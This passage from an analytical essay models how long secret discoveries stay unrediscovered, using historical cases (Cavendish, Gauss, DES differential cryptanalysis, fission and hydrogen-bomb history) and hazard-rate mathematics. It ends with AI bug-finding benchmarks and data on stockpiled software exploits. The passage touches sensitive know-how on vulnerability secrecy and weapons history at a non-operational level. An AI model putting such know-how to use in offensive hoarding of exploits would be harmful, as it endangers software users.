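The family hid the instrument but let others know that they had a secret. Hugh Chamberlen went to Paris in 1670 to sell it, but Phillips, in *Men-Midwives of the past*, writes that he fatally injured the patient on whom he tried to demonstrate it. A later occupant of the family's house in Essex found forceps and a petition to the House of Commons behind a trapdoor. The petition, described in Gooch's *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery*, hinted that the family would disclose its method for money. Other practitioners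 therefore had reason to think that a better method existed, decades before they had the forceps. None of these accounts establishes whether Chapman and Giffard designed their own instruments or had learned something about the Chamberlens'. The century that the secret lasted is therefore not necessarily the time that independent rediscovery took.

### The unpublished papers of Cavendish and Gauss

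Henry Cavendish's electrical research is better evidence, because most of it stayed in his private papers until the physicist James Clerk Maxwell published it in 1879. In December 1772 Cavendish placed a metal globe inside a hollow one, connected the two and electrified the outer one. He found no charge on the inner globe, as expected if the force between charges falls with the square of the distance. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb established the same law in 1785 by measuring the force directly. Cavendish also measured how different insulating materials affect the amount of charge that metal plates can store, an effect Michael Faraday rediscovered in 1837. In 1781 Cavendish found that the current through a conductor is proportional to the electrical force driving it, a law Georg Ohm published in 1827.

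Cavendish kept all three results private. One stayed unknown for about 12 years, one for 46 and one for more than 60. The force law was the most obvious one to look for, since Joseph Priestley had already suggested it in print in 1767. Ohm's law probably took longer because most people needed better equipment to find it. Cavendish compared currents by the strength of the shocks they gave him. Ohm had a steady source of current and could measure it with a magnetic needle. Neither was possible in 1781. An unusually skilled experimenter can have a long lead because others need better instruments to find the same result.

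Carl Friedrich Gauss's unpublished geometry is harder to date. Euclid had assumed that only one line through a given point can be parallel to a given line, and mathematicians had tried to prove this for two thousand years. In November 1824 Gauss wrote privately to the mathematician Franz Taurinus that he had developed a consistent geometry without this assumption, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. A year earlier János Bolyai, a Hungarian army officer, had written to his father that his work on parallels had created a new world out of nothing. His father urged him to publish quickly, because many things appear in several places at once, like violets in spring. Nikolai Lobachevsky presented his own version in Kazan, Russia, in February 1826.

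By these dates, Gauss came after Bolyai and only 15 months before Lobachevsky. Gauss told Taurinus that he had thought about the subject for more than thirty years, but this does not show when he worked it out. Gauss was an old friend of Bolyai's father and had known one of Lobachevsky's teachers, but there is no good evidence that either man passed on Gauss's ideas.

### Differential cryptanalysis

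The best-documented modern case, apart from public-key cryptography, is differential cryptanalysis, the code-breaking method that IBM kept secret. IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. The cipher scrambles each message in 16 rounds, using look-up tables called S-boxes that turn six bits into four. An attacker who does not know the key can't follow a single message through these rounds. Differential cryptanalysis avoids the problem by comparing two messages, m and m′, that differ in a way the attacker has chosen. Before each S-box, DES combines the message with part of the key k, using an operation (⊕) that gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. The key then cancels out of the comparison:

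(m ⊕ k) ⊕ (m′ ⊕ k) = m ⊕ m′

The attacker therefore knows how the two inputs to the S-box differ, and some output differences are much more likely than others. For one input difference in the first S-box, 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs give the same output difference. The attacker can work out the key by following the most likely differences through all the rounds and trying enough pairs of messages.

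Coppersmith, one of IBM's DES designers, disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. They chose S-boxes in which no more than 8 of the 32 input pairs with a given difference could share an output difference, and arranged the cipher so that an attacker would have to get past many S-boxes. As a result, a differential attack on the full cipher needs more than 10¹⁴ chosen messages. After discussions with the NSA, the designers kept their criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed the method.

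Academic researchers found the method about 14 years later. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break FEAL, a new cipher from the Japanese company NTT, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began their own work on it. Sean Murphy published an attack of this kind on a later version of FEAL in 1990, and papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed.

The new cipher, FEAL, seems to have contributed more to the rediscovery than any hint from IBM. Biham and Shamir (1993) say in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that FEAL motivated the first version of their attack. DES had been public since 1977, but its designers had strengthened it against this method, which probably made the method harder to discover by studying DES. Biham and Shamir found that almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker. Once researchers had FEAL as an easier target, several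 found the method within about two years.

### Fission neutrons in 1939

In January 1939, news reached New York that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each fission released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further atoms in a chain reaction, which might power a bomb. On 2 February, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought about such reactions since 1933, wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris to warn that they might need to stop publishing on the subject.

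By mid-March, two groups had independently detected the neutrons. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard, Enrico Fermi and their colleagues at Columbia University sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March. Three days later, Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to delay publication. But Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, had just published the same finding in *Nature*. Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determined whether a chain reaction was possible.

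Szilard and his friends won over Niels Bohr, leading British physicists and several American laboratories. They proposed that journals record the date of each paper without printing it, while laboratories in friendly countries exchanged manuscripts. Joliot's team refused. They doubted that everyone would comply, and thought they would lose credit and funding if a rival published first. They had also seen a news release that wrongly suggested an American group had already announced their result. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Their paper led physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

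The French team believed that nuclear laboratories everywhere were working on the problem. According to Weart, only Columbia was doing a similar experiment, because the experiment required a powerful radioactive source and an interest in chain reactions. If both groups had kept quiet, they might have gained some time. But they reached the result within days of each other, so neither could keep it secret without the other's agreement.

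### Plutonium

Attempts at secrecy had more support by the following year. In late May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper about uranium-238, which makes up more than 99 per cent of natural uranium. Turner pointed out that a nuclear reactor would turn some of it into a new element, later named plutonium:

uranium-238 + neutron → uranium-239 → element 93 → element 94 (plutonium)

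Turner predicted that plutonium would undergo fission. Plutonium was attractive for a bomb because chemists could separate it from uranium, whereas the rare form of uranium, uranium-235, is chemically almost identical to uranium-238. He delayed publication at Szilard's request.

Physicists in Britain and Germany soon had the same idea or part of it. James Chadwick, who led the nuclear research at Liverpool, recalled in a handwritten note that Joseph Rotblat had made the suggestion there in June or early July 1940. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Chadwick, 2021) reproduces the note. On 17 July 1940, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker completed a report in Berlin that proposed using element 93. Egon Bretscher and Norman Feather in Cambridge described the explosive potential of element 94 in a report of 19 December, and Fritz Houtermans did so in Germany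 in 1941.

These physicists had not seen Turner's paper, but most of them had a published hint. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had made element 93 at Berkeley and had not noticed its connection with bombs. Element 93 decays too quickly to be useful in a bomb, but the paper showed that it turns into the much longer-lived element 94. Anyone who knew Bohr and John Wheeler's 1939 theory of fission could then infer that element 94 might be as useful as uranium-235. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Birmingham, remembered that publications from Berkeley had prompted the British suggestion. In Germany, McMillan and Abelson's paper corrected von Weizsäcker's idea, according to *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026). Withholding Turner's paper therefore probably gained little time, and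 Rotblat may have had the idea even before the June issue arrived.

Making plutonium was much harder than thinking of it. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues at Berkeley submitted their discovery papers in January and March 1941, but the *Physical Review* did not print them until April 1946, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). German physicists did not repeat the discovery during the war. Popp and colleagues explain that the Germans needed a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, to make enough plutonium to study. Germany had no suitable cyclotron until near the end of the war, and some German physicists obstructed the use of captured ones in Paris and Copenhagen.

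German physicists also missed an idea that required no special equipment. In March 1940 Peierls and Otto Frisch wrote a secret memorandum explaining how nearly pure uranium-235 could explode without anything to slow the neutrons down. They estimated that a bomb would need 0.6 kilograms of uranium, when the correct figure was about 46, but their basic physics was right. They appear to have done the work in a few days. Popp and colleagues conclude that the Germans were capable of the same analysis but never did it because nobody asked them to, although historians disagree about how seriously those physicists pursued a bomb.

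Withholding a third result may have kept the Germans from using graphite in a reactor. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite suitable, but they kept the measurement secret. German physicists measured much higher absorption and chose heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart blames an incorrect German measurement and thinks that publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war. Popp and colleagues say the German measurement was correct, because German graphite contained more impurities. Even so, the American figure could have shown the Germans that purer graphite would work.

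### The hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb shows how hard it can be to establish that a rediscovery was independent. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a way to use radiation from a fission bomb to compress and ignite fusion fuel. The physicist Hans Bethe called it "a stroke of genius". About three years later, Soviet physicists had essentially the same idea, which they called the Third Idea. *Sakharov's third idea* (2012) quotes the recollection of Yuri Romanov, a close associate of Andrei Sakharov, that it emerged in spring 1954. No documents from the crucial period explain where it came from.

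Espionage helped the Soviet weapons programme. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* notes that the first Soviet atomic bomb was a copy of the American one. The spy Klaus Fuchs also passed on early American plans for a hydrogen bomb, but that design did not work, and he left Los Alamos before Teller and Ulam found one that did. A 2008 book claimed that another spy at Los Alamos had given away Teller and Ulam's design. Historians considered the case sketchy but worth investigating, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008).

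Fallout is another possible source. D. Hirsch and W. Mathews (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists website, 2025) argued that debris from the first American hydrogen bomb test may have revealed that the fuel had been strongly compressed. In such an explosion, uranium atoms absorb many neutrons in quick succession and form unusually heavy isotopes, which chemists can detect far away. American scientists collected debris from a Soviet test in August 1953, and by September a panel under Bethe had concluded that the device had produced a substantial fusion reaction but was not a true hydrogen bomb (History News Network, *A Hydrogen Bomb by Any Other Name*). The American analysis shows that the method could work, but not that Soviet scientists used it successfully.

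If they did, the Third Idea came partly from reverse engineering the American bomb from its fallout. Even without debris or spies, the size of the American explosions was a hint that a much more powerful design existed. But Soviet physicists also had their own ideas. Their 1953 device, which Sakharov called the "layer cake", released the energy of almost half a megaton of TNT, according to Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*. *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996) concludes that espionage aided the early work but that Soviet scientists developed many important ideas independently. The three years between Teller and Ulam's idea and Sakharov's are therefore not a reliable measure of how long independent rediscovery takes.

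### Discoveries on the other side of a border

War and political division can keep a published discovery from reaching foreign researchers. Separated researchers often move towards different problems, as Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found for the First World War and Borjas and Doran found for the Cold War. But foreign researchers who are unaware of a publication may still have made the discovery themselves.

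Linear programming is a method for finding the best way to share out limited resources. Leonid Kantorovich published an early version in Leningrad in 1939, while working on how a plywood company should use its machines. Western economists did not learn of his work until the late 1950s, but the method appeared in the West only eight years after he published, when George Dantzig developed it independently in 1947 while working on planning for the US Air Force. Judging by the Soviet results that surprised American mathematicians after the Cold War would overestimate how long a typical result stayed unknown across the border, because those results include only the ones Americans hadn't already found.

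### Why the table cannot give a typical interval

| Discovery | First holder | Found again | Interval | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution of x³ + ax = b | Del Ferro, about 1515 | Tartaglia, 1535 | About 20 years | Strong hint |
| Obstetric forceps | The Chamberlens, early 1600s | Chapman and Giffard, early 1700s | About a century | Unknown |
| Law of electric force | Cavendish, 1772 | Coulomb, 1785 | About 12 years | Independent |
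| Effect of insulators on stored charge | Cavendish, early 1770s | Faraday, 1837 | More than 60 years | Independent |
| Ohm's law | Cavendish, 1781 | Ohm, 1827 | 46 years | Independent |
| Non-Euclidean geometry | Gauss, by 1824 | Bolyai, 1823; Lobachevsky, 1826 | 15 months at most, on the dated evidence | Probably independent |
| Neutrons from fission | Columbia group, March 1939 | Paris group, March 1939 | None | Independent |
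| Plutonium as a bomb material | Turner, May 1940 | Rotblat, June or July 1940 | One or two months | Possibly helped by a published paper |
| Radiation implosion | Teller and Ulam, 1951 | Sakharov and colleagues, 1954 | About 3 years | Disputed |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1988 | About 14 years | Apparently independent |

The average of these intervals underestimates how long secrets last, because the table omits discoveries that nobody made again, such as a method that died with its inventor, and discoveries that are still secret. Suppose that 100 secrets each have the same constant chance of being rediscovered per year, and that they last 50 years on average. About 63 of them would be rediscovered within the first 50 years, after an average of only 21 years. A historian who knew only about those 63 would underestimate the true average by more than half.

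IBM's team, like GCHQ, disclosed its secret only after outsiders had published the same discovery. Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES his team had known, and he refused to say. If IBM knew of a stronger attack that nobody else had found, it would have had the same reason to keep it secret.

Other omissions make secrets seem to last longer than they do. When a rival catches up within days or weeks, the first discoverer usually publishes too, and the episode looks like ordinary simultaneous discovery. The Columbia group's brief attempt at secrecy is known mainly because it concerned nuclear weapons. Historians also like to write about people who were decades ahead of their time. We don't know how far these opposite biases cancel out.

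A better sample would start with a complete archive of withheld work, including results nobody had rediscovered. Cavendish's papers come closest among these cases, because Maxwell published results whether or not later scientists had matched them. The editor of the *Physical Review* provided another starting point in March 1946, when he listed 18 papers and letters on nuclear physics that their authors had withheld during the war. A historian could search wartime German and Soviet records for each result and count how many appear and how many do not.

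## How can the time to rediscovery be modelled?

The simplest model of the time to rediscovery has one number, the hazard rate λ, or the yearly chance of rediscovery for a secret that has lasted so far. In a short interval dt, the secret survives with probability 1 − λdt. If λ never changes, multiplying these probabilities over t years gives the chance that the secret still has no second discoverer:

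S(t) = e^(−λt)

Half of such secrets last longer than ln 2/λ years, their half-life, and the average secret lasts 1/λ years. If λ is 0.05 a year, the half-life is about 14 years and the average is 20. The average is higher because a few secrets last much longer than the rest. A small λ is almost equal to the yearly chance p in Clancy's 20-year estimates. For example, a p of 3 per cent corresponds to a λ of 0.0305.

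If the hazard of rediscovery is constant, a secret that has already lasted ten years is exactly as likely to last another ten as a new secret is to last its first ten. This assumption is often unrealistic, but it makes the effect of several people searching easy to see.

### Several searchers and the patent race

Suppose that N people search independently, with hazards h₁ to h_N. The secret survives only if all of them fail, so we multiply their chances of failure:

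S(t) = e^(−h₁t) × e^(−h₂t) × … × e^(−h_N t) = e^(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N)t)

The total hazard is the sum of the searchers' individual hazards. One searcher with a hazard of 0.05 per year gives the secret a half-life of about 14 years, and ten such searchers reduce it to 1.4 years.

Economists use the same mathematics to study races for patents. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, imagined n identical firms. At the start, firm i spends an amount xᵢ, which buys it a random completion date. Its chance of finishing by time t is 1 − e^(−h(xᵢ)t), where the hazard h rises with spending but eventually shows diminishing returns. The first firm to finish wins the whole prize. If the combined hazard of firm i's rivals is aᵢ, its chance of having won by time t is

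[h(xᵢ) / (aᵢ + h(xᵢ))] × [1 − e^(−(aᵢ + h(xᵢ))t)]

Suppose n firms work independently, each with the same constant hazard rate h of success. The probability that a given firm has succeeded first by a given time is its share of the total hazard, 1/n, multiplied by the probability that any firm has succeeded by then. The average wait for the first success is 1/(nh).

Doubling the number of firms need not double the total hazard, because firms adjust their spending to competition. Loury found that each firm spends less when it has more rivals, although the first discovery still comes sooner. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, assumed instead that firms keep spending only until one of them wins, and found that each firm then spends at a higher rate when it has more rivals. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, let firms vary their spending over time. She reached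 the same result as Lee and Wilde when patents are perfect, but found that extra rivals can slow every firm down if imitators share the reward.

### When the winner stays silent

These races end with the first success because the winner takes out a patent. Reinganum reasoned that with perfect patent protection, firms "can (and would) cease development if a rival preempts them". A winner who keeps quiet takes away their reason to stop. The other n − 1 firms do not know that they have lost, so they keep searching with the same hazards as before. Since a constant hazard has no memory, their failure so far does not affect their prospects. The chance that the winner still has the discovery to itself t years later is

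S(t) = e^(−(n − 1)ht)

and its lead lasts 1/((n − 1)h) years on average. With five firms and an h of 0.1, the first discovery takes two years on average and the rediscovery another two and a half. With only two firms, the figures are five years and ten.

When n equally good firms start searching at the same time, the winner's lead is on average n/(n − 1) times as long as the wait for the first discovery. With 20 firms, the lead is only 5 per cent longer than that wait. So when there are many rivals, the winner can expect the secret to last about as long as the first discovery took.

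Silence can also lead rivals to give up. In Reinganum's model, a firm that has not succeeded by a certain date concludes that the invention is impossible and abandons it. News of a success would correct that mistake. If four remaining rivals have a combined hazard of 0.4 a year and give up after five more years, there is a 14 per cent chance (e⁻²) that none of them ever makes the discovery.

A silent winner also risks a rival patenting the invention. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, studied firms that can hide an intermediate breakthrough while they race towards a final product. They found that very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing the breakthrough, as can strong legal protection for a firm that was already using an invention when someone else patented it. According to Reinganum, large rewards also make firms search harder,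 so the fields with the most hidden discoveries may also be the ones where rivals rediscover them fastest.

### Ripening and hints

Doraszelski (2003) points out an odd consequence of these memoryless models, which is that what a firm has learned from past research makes no difference to its current efforts. In practice searchers learn, instruments improve and other people publish useful results. As a discovery ripens, its hazard rises. The survival formula then becomes

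S(t) = e^(−Λ(t))

where Λ(t) is the total hazard accumulated up to time t, or the area under the hazard curve.

Suppose that the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.01 each year, which gives the secret a half-life of 11.8 years. The secret then has an 88 per cent chance of surviving five years, against 75 per cent under a constant hazard with the same half-life. Its chance of surviving 20 years is 14 per cent, against 31 per cent. A holder may therefore take comfort from several years without a rediscovery just as rivals are becoming able to make one.

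If a prerequisite for the discovery is missing, the hazard is zero until it becomes available. The 46 years between Cavendish's measurements of electric current and Ohm's law may have consisted of several decades when hardly anyone could have found the law, followed by a shorter period when many people could. A constant rate of one discovery per 46 years would describe neither period well. The hazard can also rise when the discovery is not becoming easier to make. In Reinganum's model, it rises because firms spend more as time passes, partly because they discount later costs.

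The usual way to represent a hint is to multiply the hazard:

λ(t) = m × λ₀(t)

Here λ₀ is the hazard without the hint and m is the hint's effect. Statisticians call this a proportional-hazards model. *Technological Learning and Innovation Gestation Lags at the Frontier of Science*, a 2019 paper on CERN's suppliers, used it to estimate which factors influenced how soon 740 firms applied for their first patents. If λ₀ is 0.05 and a hint triples it from the start, the chance that the secret survives 20 years falls from 37 per cent to 5 per cent. If the hint comes out only after ten years, the chance is 14 per cent.

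If nobody is searching, the hazard is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero. A multiplier therefore can't represent a hint that starts someone searching, as news of the telescope did with Galileo. For such hints, it is better to write the hazard as N × h, where N is the number of searchers and h is the hazard for each one, and consider how the hint changes both.

### Ideas of unequal difficulty

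So far the model has treated one discovery at a time. Estimates usually come from a collection of discoveries, and some of those are much easier than others. Suppose that half of all ideas have a hazard of 0.20 a year and half have a hazard of 0.01. The share that nobody has found after t years is

S(t) = ½e^(−0.20t) + ½e^(−0.01t)

The average hazard is 0.105 at the start. The table compares this mixture with a collection in which every idea has a hazard of 0.105.

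| Years | Mixture: still unfound | Identical ideas: still unfound | Easy ideas among those left in the mixture | Average hazard of those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.105 |
| 5 | 66% | 59% | 28% | 0.063 |
| 10 | 52% | 35% | 13% | 0.035 |
| 20 | 42% | 12% | 2% | 0.014 |
| 50 | 30% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | 0.010 |

After 20 years, 42 per cent of the mixed ideas are still undiscovered, compared with 12 per cent of the identical ones. The curve for the mixed ideas flattens because searchers find the easy ones early, so mostly hard ones remain, although no single idea has become harder to find.

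Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, worked out this effect for populations of people, animals and machines. In one example, four-fifths of a population have a constant hazard of 0.06 and the rest have a constant hazard of 0.01. The average starts at 0.05 and falls towards 0.01. They suggested that the same thing happens with oil discovery. Drillers tend to find the biggest and most accessible fields first, so each new discovery takes more effort even if geologists get better at finding oil.

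Vaupel and Yashin also showed that the average hazard can rise and then fall when one group's hazard rises steadily and the other group's is zero. In a set of secrets, this pattern might appear because the discoveries that were becoming more likely had run out, leaving only those that nobody could make. A historian might mistake it for a field losing interest after a burst of activity.

Real ideas probably have a whole range of hazards. If these follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, the survival formula becomes a power law:

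S(t) = (1 + θt)^(−k)

The average hazard is kθ, and a small k means that ideas differ greatly in difficulty. With k = 0.5 and θ = 0.21, the average is again 0.105, but 44 per cent of ideas have not been rediscovered after 20 years, and 21 per cent have not been after a century. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) uses a power law for the declining rate at which people find software flaws, and notes that some flaws are therefore found only after a very long time.

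A recent test of AI systems suggests how much software flaws can differ in how hard they are to find. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten small AI models four attempts each at 95 flaws that an AI system from their company, AISLE, had already found. When the models also had a short briefing on the software, all ten found 21 of the flaws, and none found another 11. The models' individual success rates ranged from 40 to 68 per cent. At those rates, if the models' results had been unrelated, we would expect fewer than one flaw to be found by all ten and fewer than one to be missed by all ten.

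### Why a discovery that someone has made is easier than average

The holder of a secret knows one more thing about it, which is that somebody has already found it. Return to the mixture of hazards of 0.20 and 0.01, and suppose that these are the rates for a single searcher. In one year, that searcher finds an easy idea with probability 1 − e^(−0.20), or 18.1 per cent, and a hard one with probability 1 − e^(−0.01), or 1.0 per cent. Since the two kinds are equally common, the chance that an idea found within a year is easy is

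18.1 / (18.1 + 1.0) ≈ 95 per cent

If one equally capable rival now starts looking for it, the chance that the secret lasts 20 years is only 6 per cent. For an idea picked at random, it would be 42 per cent. In general, when the search has been short, the expected hazard of an idea that somebody has found is

average hazard + (variance of the hazards / average hazard)

which is about 0.19 in this example, nearly twice the average. The more ideas vary in difficulty, the bigger the difference. If they were all equally difficult, there would be none.

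Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, derived the equivalent result for failures. If θ(i) is the chance that a method misses fault i, two independent applications of the method both miss it with probability θ(i)². The average of θ² across all faults exceeds the square of the average θ by the variance of θ. So even if two searches are independent for each fault, a failure in one makes a failure in the other more likely, because missed faults tend to be harder to find than detected ones.

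This reasoning assumes that the same things are easy to find for the discoverer and the rivals. Littlewood and colleagues also considered two different methods, and showed that the result then depends on the covariance of their difficulties, which measures whether faults that are hard to find with one method tend to be hard to find with the other. The covariance can be zero or negative. A discoverer with a unique instrument, data set or skill may quickly find something that would take anyone else decades.

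| Discoverer's hazard for ideas that are easy / hard for the rival | Chance that an idea found in a year is easy for the rival | Chance that it lasts another 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 / 0.01 (same strengths) | 95% | 6% |
| 0.20 / 0.20 (finds everything easy) | 50% | 42% |
| 0.01 / 0.20 (opposite strengths) | 5% | 78% |

Discoverers would need to name something they had that their rivals lacked to justify placing themselves in the bottom row, as they may be tempted to do, and cleverness is weak grounds if the rivals are clever too.

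A long search also weakens the inference. In the example, if the discoverer succeeds only after more than about 16 years of looking, the idea is more likely to be hard than easy. Earlier failures by other people weaken it too. If others have spent 20 years in total on a problem before a newcomer solves it within a year, the chance that it was easy drops from 95 to 29 per cent. But the newcomer can use this figure only if they are sure that the others didn't succeed in secret.

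### Searchers who use the same methods

Adding up hazards assumes that searchers are independent, but people in the same field often share training, software and ideas about what is worth trying. Consider ten rivals who all use one method. There is a 50 per cent chance that the method can find a particular secret at all, and if it can, each rival has a hazard of 0.1. The chance that the secret lasts five years is

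0.5 + 0.5e^(−10 × 0.1 × 5) ≈ 50 per cent

Now give each rival a different method, with its own separate 50 per cent chance of being suitable. The figure becomes

(0.5 + 0.5e^(−0.1 × 5))¹⁰ ≈ 11 per cent

Ten people with the same method are therefore much less likely to rediscover a randomly chosen secret than ten people with different methods. But if the holder found the secret with the method that all ten rivals share, the method certainly works, and the secret has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five years. Searchers who share methods make the same discoveries many times and cannot make others.

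Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how bug-finding scales with the number of machines. They studied tools that look for software bugs by generating huge numbers of test inputs, using more than four years of processor time on nearly 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, the same tool should find a given set of known bugs in half the time. But finding each additional bug in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines by a constant factor, perhaps two. In their illustration, a company increases its machines a hundredfold, to 2.5 million, and finds five more critical bugs. After the company has fixed them, an attacker with the same tool and 250 million machines would find at most about five others.

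The mixed-difficulty model can explain this. With M machines, a bug's hazard is M times its hazard with one, so bugs already within reach turn up much faster. Suppose there are as many bugs with hazards between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1, and so on down the scale. Each tenfold increase in machines then brings one more of these groups within reach, adding about as many new bugs as the previous increase did.

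Different tools together find more flaws than repeated runs of one tool, although not always many more. In Simecek and colleagues' test, four attempts by the best model found 65 of the 95 flaws, while one attempt by each of the four leading models found 68 on average. All ten models together, with four attempts each, found 84.

AI could make researchers' methods more alike. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes a common prediction that the more researchers rely on the same model, the more similar their analytical choices will become. Using different models may add little variety. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models from four companies to read papers and propose new hypotheses. They measured variety with a score that counts very similar proposals as less than one each. In materials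 science, ten proposals from a single model amounted to 2.9 distinct hypotheses, and ten from ten different models to only 3.6. In biology the figure rose from 2.6 to 3.1. But all the models were responding to the same papers, and two similar proposals could still lead to different discoveries, so the experiment is better evidence that AI models suggest similar hypotheses than that they would reach the same results.

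### Estimating the hazard rate

Using the model requires a rule for what counts as the same discovery. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three AI models three attempts at each of six known bugs, and counted an attempt as successful only if the AI found the bug assigned to that task. Finding a different bug in the same file did not count, even if it was another of the six, though an attacker who only needs a way into the program might be able to use either. Under this rule, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of its 18 attempts (28 per cent), but found three of the six bugs (50 per cent) at least once.

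Researchers also need to know how many people are searching, how hard they are trying, when the prerequisites became available and what hints have come out. The long-run forecast depends so much on how widely the hazards vary that an average hazard is not enough. To measure that variation, researchers need to see how often different searchers find each item, including the items that they all miss. They should also let each searcher try more than once, because in Simecek and colleagues' test a single attempt found on average only 68 per cent of what the same model found in four. However, the models in that test were told which files to examine, which is a strong hint, and AI had already found every flaw in the set. Both would make rediscovery look easier than it is for an ordinary flaw.

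Estimates should include secrets that nobody has rediscovered yet. For a constant hazard, the standard estimate is

λ = number of rediscoveries / total years for which the secrets were at risk

Suppose researchers follow 100 secrets for ten years, and others rediscover 20 of them after an average of five years. The total time at risk is 20 × 5 + 80 × 10, or 900 years, so λ is 20/900, or about 0.022 per year. If the researchers knew only about the 20 rediscoveries, they would divide 20 by 100 years and get 0.20 per year, which is nine times too high.

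Rediscoveries that stay hidden bias the estimate the other way. If there are many searchers and only a quarter of those who succeed announce it, the first public rediscovery arrives at about a quarter of the true rate. A true hazard of 0.20 per year would then be estimated as 0.05, and a half-life of 3.5 years as 14 years.

With only one rival, the effect can be even more misleading. Suppose that the rival has a hazard of 0.20 and a 25 per cent chance of announcing a success. The share of secrets that appear to have no second discoverer after t years is

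0.75 + 0.25e^(−0.20t)

After 20 years, about 75 per cent of the secrets have not been publicly rediscovered, although the rival has 98 per cent of all the secrets. The curve flattens as it would if three-quarters of the secrets were impossible to rediscover, so the public record alone can't show whether the discoveries are very hard or rivals are keeping quiet.

Better data must come from sources that record duplicate discoveries even when the finders do not publish. Companies that pay outsiders to report software flaws can record these duplicates because they see when a second person reports the same flaw. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used data from such programmes for the Chromium and Firefox browsers, and noted that research on rediscovery was still sparse. Even these records omit people who find a flaw and keep it for their own use.

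## What do software vulnerabilities show about rates of rediscovery?

Software vulnerabilities provide the most direct measurements of how often people rediscover secrets. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a computer do something its owner did not intend. Reports of vulnerabilities are dated, and engineers can check whether two reports describe the same flaw. Some finders keep vulnerabilities secret so that spies or criminals can use them to break into computers before the developer releases a fix. The holder of such a secret needs to know the chance of a collision, in which someone else independently finds the same vulnerability.

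Two studies published in 2017 tried to measure the chance of rediscovery and reached different answers. Both cover a period before AI could find many serious flaws, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest.

### A private collection of exploits

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, obtained data on 207 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of one or more vulnerabilities. The data came from a group they code-named BUSBY, whose researchers had found nearly all the vulnerabilities themselves since 2002. Governments used many of the group's products. Ablon and Bogart worked out how many of the vulnerabilities were still secret in March 2016.

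| Status in March 2016 | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Not publicly known | 79 |
| Someone else had disclosed the vulnerability | 75 |
| BUSBY had disclosed it | 8 |
| Changes to the software had removed it, without anyone publicly identifying it | 21 |
| Uncertain | 24 |

They reported that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile within a year, that about 40 per cent of the exploits had become public over the 14 years of the data, and that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average. These figures are hard to reconcile. If the yearly chance were always 5.7 per cent, the share found in 14 years would be

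1 − (1 − 0.057)¹⁴ ≈ 56 per cent

The hazard would fall with age if outsiders found the easy vulnerabilities first, but the shortfall is not evidence of this, because hardly any of the exploits were 14 years old. BUSBY had found more than three-quarters of those with a recorded year in 2007 or later. Applying 5.7 per cent a year to the time since BUSBY found each one gives about 31 per cent, not 56. The 40 per cent includes eight that BUSBY disclosed itself. Without them it falls to 36 per cent, which is still slightly more than a constant 5.7 per cent a year predicts.

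The 5.7 per cent is probably too low, because it is the median of the yearly figures and a few years with many disclosures barely affect it. The same method gives 0.87 per cent for 90 days and zero for 30 days. The zero means that nobody disclosed anything in at least half of the 30-day periods, not that a secret is perfectly safe for a month.

The 6.9-year average comes from a better method, which accounts for how long the surviving exploits had already lasted. If the hazard is constant, this average implies a rate of 1/6.9, or 0.145 a year, and a 13.5 per cent chance of disclosure in the first year. This may be too high, since the calculation used only 127 exploits and left out those that software changes had removed before anyone publicly identified the flaw. It also counted an exploit that relied on several vulnerabilities as lost when only one of them became public. The true rate for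 BUSBY's collection was probably between the two estimates.

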